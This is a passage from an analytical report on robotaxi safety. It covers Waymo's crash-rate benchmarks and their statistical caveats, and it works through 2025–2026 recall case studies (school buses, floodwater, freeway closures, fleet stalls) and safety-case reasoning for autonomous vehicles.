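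Three crashes are too few for a precise estimate. A fleet could have three by chance if its long-run average over that distance was anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reported that a crash in November 2026, after the period covered by these data, involved two Waymo cars and left one person with life-threatening injuries. Police were still investigating. If both cars meet Waymo's criteria, this crash will raise the count from three to five, because the company counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes.

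Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers should count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles, the same record as a robotaxi that hits a human-driven car after 100 miles. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, so dividing human crashes, rather than crashed vehicles, by miles would make a robotaxi fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

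Waymo also corrects for crashes that human drivers never report. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the recorded human rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for crashes that deploy an airbag or cause a serious injury.

The adjustment for location has a larger effect. If Waymo's cars drive a tenth of their miles in one district, that district's human crash rate gets a tenth of the weight in the benchmark. The benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, but Teoh and colleagues used 1.27 for a wider region that includes Oakland. Unreported crashes explain a factor of about 1.5 in this difference, and the remaining factor of 3.6 must come from location, different years and other differences in the data. Some adjustment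 for location is clearly right because crashes are more common in dense districts, but Waymo's result for San Francisco depends heavily on it.

For all four cities together, the two methods nearly agree. Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes, and Waymo's latest figure is 82%.

Outsiders can recompute most of Waymo's results because the company publishes its mileage by area, the crash counts for human drivers and the identification number of each federal crash report it used. But they have to trust the company's mileage figures and its description of each crash.

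In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman objects to comparing new robotaxis with a human average that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars without modern safety features. An insurance study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo accounts for the older cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Drunk driving is harder to account for because nobody knows how many miles sober people drive in each city.

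### Crash types and empty cars

Jang examined what kinds of crashes robotaxis have, rather than how often they crash. This doesn't require mileage, so the comparison can include every company that reports to NHTSA. An AI model sorted the companies' written accounts into the crash types that NHTSA uses for human drivers. Jang then compared 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, or only the driverless ones among them, with a national sample of police-reported crashes.

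Two types of crash consistently made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. For turns across another vehicle's path, the driverless share was 23% to 46% of the human share, depending on how serious a crash had to be for Jang to count it. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 19% to 56%. In rear-end crashes, the driverless car ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times that another vehicle ran into it.

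These results fit Waymo's figures, in which intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell most and rear-end crashes least. They also fit Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a review of 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The robotaxis may still have contributed, since a car that brakes abruptly is easier to hit. Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact, but this is only an indirect check.

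Jang also found a reason for caution about all studies that rely on the companies' accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the robotaxi had struck the other vehicle, but the AI model recognised only seven of these from the text. Jang therefore used the contact points for the rear-end result. Of 112 accounts of crashes in which an airbag deployed, 20 mentioned nothing that would have made the crash reportable. Teoh and colleagues avoided that error by using NHTSA's separate airbag field.

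Empty cars also complicate comparisons of injury rates. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. In Jang's data, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes, compared with 66% of the human-driven ones. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is partly due to cars driving with no one inside, but empty cars can't account for most of it. If every car carried passengers, and the share of crashes with injuries rose from 28% to 44% as a result, the reduction would still be roughly 72%. Crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%, and Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

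### New cities, freeways and software

Insurers have to decide how far a good record in one city applies to the next. Jang (2026) studied this in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, using 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026. The paper estimates that the vehicles drove 116 million miles, based on interpolation between Waymo's published totals. Crash rates, which include minor crashes, ranged from 2.90 per million miles in Phoenix to 10.15 in Austin.

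Insurers usually blend a city's own crash rate with the average for all cities, and give the city's own rate more weight the more miles its cars have driven. Austin's rate, based on only 7.3 million miles, gets a weight of 0.115, while Phoenix's, based on the most miles, gets 0.455. Austin's estimated rate is 0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59, or about 6.1 crashes per million miles, which is much closer to the average of 5.59 than to Austin's own rate of 10.15.

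Jang's model predicts a fleet's crash rate in a new city using crash records from cities with similar streets, population and human crashes. For Miami it predicts between 0.045 and 11.3 crashes per million miles, a 250-fold range. The middle estimate, 0.68, is hard to believe because the rate was 6.98 in San Francisco, the most similar city by the model's measure. The middle estimates for Boston and Denver are also far below the rate in any city studied. The paper's simulations suggest that about twelve cities, instead of four, would be needed to show reliably that using data from similar cities improves the forecasts.

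Waymo reports 87% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark over its first 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. It also reports no crashes with serious injuries, but this is weak evidence of safety because human drivers would have had only about two over that distance.

Waymo's published crash reductions apply only to surface streets. The company has begun to use freeways but says it has driven too few miles on them for a statistical comparison. Crashes at freeway speeds can be much more severe, and a car that stops in a freeway lane is more dangerous than one that stops on a side street.

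The third change is in the software. Waymo combines the miles driven on all its software versions, so the average could hide a recent deterioration. Subtracting the totals in the March data release from those in the June release gives a rough check. In those three months the fleet drove 50.7 million miles and had about 27 injury crashes, while human drivers would be expected to have about 161 over the same distance. The reduction is 83%, about the same as before, although late reports or revised data could change that figure.

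That one quarter covers slightly more miles than Teoh and colleagues' whole study. At this pace, Waymo has about two injury crashes a week. If an update doubled that rate, a month of data would probably be enough to suspect a problem, but by then the cars would have driven about 17 million miles with the new software. If the serious-injury rate doubled, the change would be much harder to detect, because there would be about one such crash a quarter instead of one every two quarters.

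The company's confidence intervals also treat crashes as independent, so they can't allow for a shared fault that has not yet appeared.

Data on deaths can't yet show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. In Teoh and colleagues' study, human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national rate of 1.09 deaths used earlier, partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts twice. At the study's rate, Waymo would have had 1.1 fatal crashes over its 50 million miles. It had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same result.

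At the same rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. Waymo reports three crashes with serious injuries or worse, which would include any fatal crashes, but it does not list deaths separately. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time and none about 0.3% of the time, so the evidence that Waymo is safer would be much stronger if none of the three was fatal. This calculation assumes that Waymo's streets are as dangerous as those in the study. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

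### A good average and concentrated risk

Koopman accepts a lower average crash rate as a minimum requirement but argues that it isn't enough. In a thought experiment, automated cars replace all human drivers in the United States, and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. But every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Few people would accept this result despite the large improvement in the average.

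He calls such patterns "risk hot spots". They may involve a vulnerable group, a repeated traffic violation or a particular design fault, such as driving into floodwater. He would set a separate limit for each kind of risk, so that a good result on one could not offset a bad result on another. A fleet would have to crash no more often than human drivers, avoid transferring risk to pedestrians, and not break traffic laws without good reason.

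In Waymo's data, injury crashes with pedestrians fell by 93% and those with cyclists by 86%, which is evidence against a broad shift of risk from passengers to people outside the car. Teoh and colleagues' earlier data are less conclusive for cyclists because they include only three such crashes. The rate could be anywhere from 62% lower than that of human drivers to almost four times as high.

The published tables also don't separate children from adults or school zones from other streets, so investigators have to look for such patterns in individual crash reports. If all seven of Waymo's injury crashes with pedestrians had involved children near schools, the average for pedestrians would be the same. There is no evidence that they did, though federal investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

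The main reply is that delay also leads to deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study in which putting slightly safer cars on the road early prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, published by the Governors Highway Safety Association, the association's head, Jonathan Adkins, complains that people expect automated cars to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

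Based on Waymo's latest quarter, taking its fleet off the road for three months would lead to about 134 more injury crashes, if its benchmark is right and human drivers would drive the same miles instead. Koopman warns that robotaxis may also add traffic by making trips cheaper. But at Waymo's current rates, they would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

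The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Koopman argues that a good average should not excuse a known concentration of risk, but he doesn't want to hold back cars that already crash less often than human drivers until their average improves further. The harm caused by delay is a strong argument against withdrawing a whole fleet for every fault, but a weak one against making an operator fix the fault or keep its cars away from schools until it has.

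### Harm without a collision

A car can endanger people without hitting anything, but crash rates include only collisions. Koopman lists robotaxis that blocked fire trucks, passed stopped school buses and drove against traffic. The 74 incidents that San Francisco's fire department recorded would hardly affect a crash rate, and neither would the stoppage in Wuhan if no vehicle hit a stranded car.

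Even some collisions are missing from crash records. Understanding AI reports that in October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. There was no shoulder, so it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles drove round it safely, but just over two minutes after it stopped, an SUV tried to pass it and collided with a pickup truck. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

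The account mentions no contact with the Waymo. Waymo leaves crashes without such contact out of its comparison because police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that nobody hit. The rule treats both sides alike, but it excludes crashes that a badly placed safe stop can cause among other vehicles, and robotaxis may cause these more often than human drivers do.

A useful record of these events would include how long each car blocked a lane, how many cars stopped at the same time, how long each emergency vehicle was delayed, and the number of traffic violations per million miles. NHTSA's crash reports were not designed to collect this information. Operators probably have much of it already, because their cars record where they stop and for how long.

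### Crashes without miles

Other American companies disclose much less than Waymo. They must report crashes, but IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that they don't have to report mileage and that only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles.

Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless cars run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors that stopped driverless service in 2023. Of these crashes, 32 were in San Francisco, where Cruise's cars would have had to drive about 13 million miles to match the human crash rate. Cruise had reported about three-quarters of a million driverless miles to a California regulator, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, a 2024 paper. That total doesn't cover the whole period of the 41 crashes, so dividing the crashes by those miles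 would give a meaningless rate.

For Zoox, another robotaxi company, the researchers found ten police-reportable crashes but no public mileage figures, so it is impossible to tell whether that is a good record or a terrible one.

Companies fill in crash reports differently. When no one is in the driver's seat, Waymo enters "None" as the type of operator, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that a researcher who selects only the "None" entries from 2021 to 2024 gets 455 crashes from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. A study of those entries would seem to cover the whole industry but would be based almost entirely on Waymo's crashes.

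Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require operators to report monthly mileage for each location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. Outsiders could then calculate crash rates for every operator. They also want each crash to have one clearly marked main report, because they had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents before they could begin their analysis.

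## Case reports of fleets that failed, 2025 and 2026

The best-documented fleet failures of 2025 and 2026 barely affect crash rates, because nearly all of them involved no collision. Robotaxis stalled together in San Francisco and Wuhan. Elsewhere, cars running the same software drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes, one after another.

American cases are easier to study because a company that finds a safety defect has to file a recall report with NHTSA, the federal regulator. For a robotaxi fleet, a recall usually means a software update or new limits on where the cars may drive. Waymo writes the reports on its own cars, so the causes listed are the company's own findings, but the reports are far more specific than anything Baidu had published about Wuhan by September 2026.

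### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Traffic lights went dark at major junctions. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that Waymo cars stopped mid-ride across the city and that videos showed several standing in the street with hazard lights flashing. There is no reliable count of the stalled cars.

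The cars had a rule to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. A car could also send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Hoodline (2025) quotes Waymo as saying that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose the remote workers can answer six requests a minute and usually receive three. If a power cut raises the number received to nine, the backlog grows by three a minute. After half an hour, 90 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes. The cars behind it may then get stuck and send requests of their own.

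Photographs of the stoppage show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A Stanford CIS commentary points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a remote service that treats every car as independent.

The backlog may not explain every stall. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, so some cars may have been unable to reach anyone. Nobody has established how many cars stalled for each reason.

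During the power cut, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company later began updating every car to give it more information about regional power cuts. The update should let cars cross more dark junctions without requesting help, but no one can say it has solved the problem until it works in another large power cut.

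Waymo's rule for a single car at a dark junction worked thousands of times that day. Testing of the whole service, including the remote workers, was the weak safeguard. The situation was foreseeable, since Koopman and Widen had raised it in 2024. Waymo could have simulated it by having several hundred virtual cars send requests to the remote service at once.

### Wuhan's unexplained stoppage

At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in the road in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, with no visible cause such as a power cut. Nobody was hurt. The police blamed a "system failure", a term too vague to identify the cause. The Chinese press was more specific, saying that a lost cloud connection triggered the safe stop.

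If that report is right, the weak safeguard was the design, because the cars stopped where they were instead of driving to the kerb.

The press account doesn't explain why about nine-tenths of the Wuhan fleet did not stall. Those cars may have been parked, connected to a different server or running a different version of the software. The reason determines whether a similar failure could stop all 1,000 cars.

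Apollo Go's service in Wuhan resumed in August, after about four months, but only in outlying districts. No cause had been published, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had fixed the fault or only reduced the number of cars and streets it could affect.

### Stopped school buses

All 50 American states require drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that has stopped on an undivided two-lane road (Education Week, 2026). The bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a hinged sign on its side. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car came out of a side street and stopped for such a bus, then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side while children were getting off. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation in October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

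Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A long-standing feature kept the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off.

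The dangerous behaviour came from an old feature combined with a new predictor, so a test of either one alone could have missed it. Developers guard against such faults with *regression testing*, repeating the old tests after every change. The filing doesn't describe what tests the August release had passed.

Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a fix and installed it between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. According to NHTSA, the fleet drove about two million miles a week. At that rate, it drove roughly 11 million miles between the first known incident, on 22 September, and the decision to fix the fault.

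The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had told it about the software update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of these may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, but that can't explain an incident on 19 December, when a Waymo car drove through the opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus.

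The counts also suggest that the recall covered only part of the problem. By 1 December, Waymo had received 20 citations in Austin alone since the start of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). At least eight of these were not among the 12 that Waymo linked to the fault. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) mentions six cases in Atlanta since May. Any that happened before the August release must have had a different cause.

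One later incident certainly had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates accidents. No crash followed, and five human drivers also passed the bus.

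Remote confirmation was therefore involved in both incidents. The answers came too late in the San Francisco stoppage, and the worker's answer was wrong in this one. The November software update couldn't prevent a worker's mistake. A stricter design might keep the car waiting while its cameras still detect flashing red lights, whatever the worker replies, but the car would then sometimes wait for a bus that had broken down.

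In a letter of 20 November, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving in the district while children were getting on and off buses. Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether the company would do so. Waymo refused, according to the district. The company pointed to its overall safety record, and human drivers in the United States also pass school buses, an estimated 42 million times a year. But pausing for a few hours on school days would have been a relatively small burden on the company while it found out whether the fix worked.

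In November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, fewer than the 3,067 in the recall filing, and the press reports don't explain the difference.

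The rate of incidents may have fallen sharply after the fix even if most of them came later, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, while the period after it lasted almost a year. But the recall clearly didn't end the incidents, and the safety engineer Koopman reached the same conclusion in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, months before the query.

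Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 25 March. Waymo's claim covers roughly five months of school, excluding the summer holidays. If citations had still been arriving at an average of one a month, the chance of getting none in that time would be less than 1%. The cars' behaviour has therefore probably improved, although much later than the original fix. There may still have been incidents that no camera or police officer recorded.

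### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, but slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because driving into deep water can make a car lose control, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

The car had already detected the water, so better sensors would not have prevented this. The weak safeguard was the design rule for what the car should do next. Such a rule is hard to write, because most standing water is shallow and a car that stops for every puddle on a fast road may get hit from behind. The filing doesn't explain why Waymo's software allowed the car to continue.

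On the same day, Waymo restricted its cars' operating conditions, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This interim remedy reduced the number of floods the cars would encounter but did not change how they would respond to one. It depended on an environment model, because the weather data and maps had to show where the water would be. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy, and NHTSA (2026) reminded the company in its reply to the filing that it had to describe one.

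The restrictions did not keep every car out of floodwater. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because robotaxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The report doesn't give the speed limits on those streets, so it is unclear whether the weather controls failed on fast roads or Waymo's April definition of the defect was too narrow because it left out slower ones.

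### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo cars began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, and the following spring some drove into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April. In each, a car drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a zone of planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

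On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane and entered lanes with active construction. One passenger told CBS News that in May his robotaxi sped up despite construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May.

In the recall filing, Waymo attributed the incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. For example, a car might have moved away from a vehicle drifting towards it and passed between two cones. Designers have to change the software's priorities if it detects the cones but gives them too little weight, and improve its perception if it doesn't detect them.

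Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and, from 16 June, installed software that recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more weight and slows the car if it may be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote workers to help. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the update.

The remedy did not prevent further incidents. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), Waymo's next filing on closed lanes, 26E086, lists 11 more, with eight between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. Waymo says none of them led to a collision or injury.

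*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles. The next day, a Waymo car on a San Francisco freeway tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and video of the encounter circulated widely.

On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures. Waymo then also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the ban didn't apply. It continued freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

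On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company was still working on a permanent fix and would keep the cars off freeways in the meantime. Unlike the weather controls for floods, this restriction doesn't require anyone to predict where the hazard will be, so it should prevent further incursions on freeways for as long as it lasts, though Waymo gives up its freeway service during that time.

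### What a test could have found

For each fault, the table lists a test that might have revealed it in advance. The Wuhan entry relies on the press account being correct.

| Fault | Weakest safeguard | Test that might have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog of requests in San Francisco | Testing | Send requests from hundreds of virtual cars at once |
| Cars stopping in the road in Wuhan | Design | Cut the cloud link to a whole simulated fleet |
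| Moving off from a stopped school bus | Testing | Repeat recorded bus encounters with every new release |
| Wrong answer from a remote worker | Design | Show workers recorded buses and count their mistakes |
| Slowing for floodwater without stopping | Design | Drive towards simulated deep water on a fast road |
| Cars entering floods despite weather controls | Environment model | Compare the controls with records of past floods |
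| Driving into planned roadworks | Environment model | Compare the cars' maps with published closures |
| Driving between cones | Design, perhaps also the environment model | Vary cones, lighting and nearby traffic on a track |

Some of these tests are easy to run. Replaying a few hundred school-bus encounters takes a computer a few hours and doesn't require anyone to imagine a new situation. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, so it probably had plenty of recorded encounters to use. But a replay is useful only if someone has defined the right result. A program that checks only for collisions would approve a car that drove around a stopped bus without hitting anyone.

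The flood case shows the same problem in a specification. If the specification allowed a car to enter deep water slowly, the car could pass a test by slowing down when it should have stopped. Repeating the test would not have exposed the mistake. An engineer, or someone who has driven on flooded roads, would have had to point it out.

Better information would help with planned roadworks more than extra driving tests would. A road authority knows about a planned closure in advance, and a car that receives this information can choose another route before its cameras can see a cone. But advance information can't include a lane that police closed two minutes ago, and crews may not place their cones where the plan shows them, so the car must also be able to recognise a closure for itself.

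A car can also lose track of someone it has already detected. On the same day as its second closed-lane recall, Waymo filed another, 26E087, which also covered 4,488 vehicles. According to AutoSpies, it followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction appeared clear, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. A simulation in which a lorry passed between the car and the officer could have revealed the fault. Waymo finished installing a fix on 6 November, almost six months after the crash.

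Three of the faults in these recalls involved a conflict between two reasonable aims. A car should stay stopped for a school bus, but it should also keep out of a bus's way. It should avoid floodwater without becoming an obstacle on a fast road, and avoid other vehicles without entering a closed lane. Developers who test each aim separately may never find out which one takes priority when they conflict. They could test the aims together, for example by placing a slow lorry next to a line of cones, although the number of combinations grows quickly as the software gets more features.

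### Why a fix needs its own tests

A fix may remove one cause of a failure and leave others in place. The school-bus update changed how cars treat priority vehicles, but a remote worker could still give a car a wrong answer. Before closing such a case, a developer should check whether the fix would have prevented every known incident, including those that don't fit the suspected cause. Here the incidents include Austin's 20 citations, and any that the update would not have prevented needed another remedy.

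Tests designed around known incidents can also be too narrow. After the events in Phoenix, Waymo improved its cars' awareness of freeway closures. Cars in the Bay Area then entered closed lanes in a different way, by driving between cones. Testing the first fix only at closed ramps would not have shown how the cars would behave at lanes closed with cones.

Even a broad trial can miss a fault that is common enough to cause repeated incidents in a fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo's cars passed 300 freeway closures a day between 1 October and 9 November, or 12,000 in total. The 11 incursions in that period would amount to about one per 1,100 closures. At that rate, a track trial with 300 closures would have had only about a one in four chance of producing an incursion. A 95% chance would have required almost 3,300 closures.

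Incursions may also come in clusters, which would weaken the evidence. Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May, and three drove into one construction zone on 5 November. If several cars misread the same line of cones, the repeated errors add little information about how the software would handle a different line. A useful trial would therefore cover many different closures, with fewer runs at each.

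AutoSpies' summary of the filing lists no incursions between 25 June, when the cars began returning to freeways, and 1 October. At the autumn rate, there would have been about 27 in those 14 weeks. Either something changed around the end of September, such as the software, the roadworks or the amount of freeway driving, or earlier incidents were not counted. If something changed, the summer fix may have worked under the conditions Waymo tested and failed under new ones.

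A tighter restriction needs testing like any other change to the system. Engineers can apply a proposed restriction to past trips and check whether it would have kept each car out of danger. For the April flood, they could check whether the new controls would have closed that road based on the weather data available an hour beforehand. They should also test against floods that weren't used to design the controls. Otherwise the test shows only that the restriction would have prevented the incident that prompted it.

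### What case reports leave out

These reports don't show how often a Waymo car fails to stop for a school bus. Calculating that rate would require the number of stopped buses the cars encountered, as well as the number they passed. The same is true of closed lanes and floods. The fleet covered by the recalls also grew by 18%, from 3,791 vehicles in the flood filing in May to 4,488 in the second closed-lane filing in November, so even a constant failure rate per car would have produced more incidents.

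Large incident counts call for the same caution. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* describes a CNN analysis from June that found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres or struggled with obstacles. Waymo replied that the problems were largely isolated. Waymo runs more than half a million trips a week, so hundreds of incidents could still mean a low rate, but CNN probably found only some of the incidents that happened.

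The number of reported incidents depends heavily on how closely a fleet is monitored. Austin has had cameras on all 519 of its school buses since 2024, according to School Transportation News (2026). A city without such cameras might have just as many violations and report none, so Austin's 20 citations don't show that Waymo's cars behaved worse there than in other cities. Likewise, the long list of American recalls doesn't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than Baidu's, because Waymo has to file public reports on its defects and Baidu has published much less about Wuhan.

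Case reports also omit failures that someone prevented. If an engineer repeats the school-bus tests, finds that a new release makes cars move off too early and cancels the release, no car passes a bus and Waymo has nothing to recall. Outsiders can therefore count only the faulty releases that reached the road.

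## Safety cases and approval: judging whether the evidence is enough

A developer has to judge a new software release before it has any record on the road. It can draw on proofs, simulations, trials and the record of earlier versions. No single result settles whether the release is safe, so the developer combines the results in a safety case. Depending on the jurisdiction, either the developer or a regulator decides whether the case is strong enough.

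### A safety case for closed lanes

*Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021), by the American driverless-truck developer Aurora, describes a safety case as a claim, a structured argument for it and the evidence behind the argument. For example, a robotaxi operator can't show that its fleet will never enter a closed lane, so it might claim at most one entry per 10,000 closures. At that rate, a fleet that passes 300 closures a day might enter a closed lane about once a month, so the operator also has to argue that a car in a closed lane will stop before it reaches a road worker.

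To stay out of a closed lane, a car has to recognise the closure and then plan a path around it. The operator offers four pieces of evidence that its cars do both. The numbers are illustrative.

| Evidence | Result | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The planner never crosses a boundary that the car has marked as closed | The car may not mark the boundary |
| Simulation | 20 entries in 1 million virtual closures | Real closures may be harder to recognise |
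| Track trial | No entries in 300 closures | The true rate could still be 1% |
| Service | No recorded entries in 30,000 closures | The software or the streets may change |

This looks like a good case. The service record alone supports the claimed limit by the 3/n bound, and the other results are consistent with that limit.

Suppose everyone involved assumed that crews mark closures with cones. The proof defines a closed lane as one behind a line of cones. The simulator puts cones at every virtual closure, and the track crew set out cones because they copied the simulator's scenarios. The service record has the same gap because the operator's software counts an entry only when a car crosses a line of cones. Cars could be driving every week into lanes closed with tape, and none of the four results would change.

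Suppose each of the four methods has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If the methods fail independently, one such fault in 10,000 will escape all four. But if a shared assumption hides 5% of these faults from every method, at least 500 in 10,000 will escape all four. Engineers make the same mistake of assuming independence when they multiply the failure rates of separately written programs.

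A real case resembled this example. On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi run by Zoox, an Amazon company, drove into a fire scene that had heavy smoke hiding it and no cones around it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) records that the car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. Firefighters placed cones only after it had reversed. Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis. The filing attributes the defect to software that may not detect smoke, not to an assumption about cones, but tests in which cones surrounded every fire could easily have missed the defect.

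An assessor can look for shared assumptions by listing what must be true for each result to count and checking whether anything appears more than once. At least one piece of evidence should come from people who didn't start from the developer's assumptions. In the example, the operator could compare its cars' routes with closures logged by the police and the road authority, whose logs would include lanes closed without cones.

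### How Zoox adds up risk

Zoox published its safety case framework in August 2026, when it began charging passengers in Las Vegas. Its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so a safety driver can't supervise it on the road. In Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, Zoox vice president Qi Hommes says the company therefore relied more on simulation and analysis than on mileage.

Zoox's engineers use several methods to find hazards. In failure modes and effects analysis, they start with one part, such as a brake sensor, and work out what would happen if it failed. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They use system-theoretic process analysis to find dangerous interactions between parts that all work correctly, for example when a remote worker approves a route after looking at a delayed picture.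 They then use the hazards they find to write safety requirements and test scenarios.

Zoox estimates the remaining risk from the driving software, the vehicle and the company's operations, including mistakes by remote workers. It adds these up and expresses the total as miles per collision, per injury and per death. The risks have to be added as rates, before converting the total to a distance. For example, if the software causes one collision per million miles, the vehicle one per 5 million and operations one per 10 million, the total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3 collisions per million miles, or about one every 770,000 miles.

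For the software's share, Zoox searches simulated traffic for the conditions most likely to cause a collision, then weights the results by how often its fleet meets those conditions. It also replays recorded drives and uses a closed course to stage some situations that are hard to simulate accurately.

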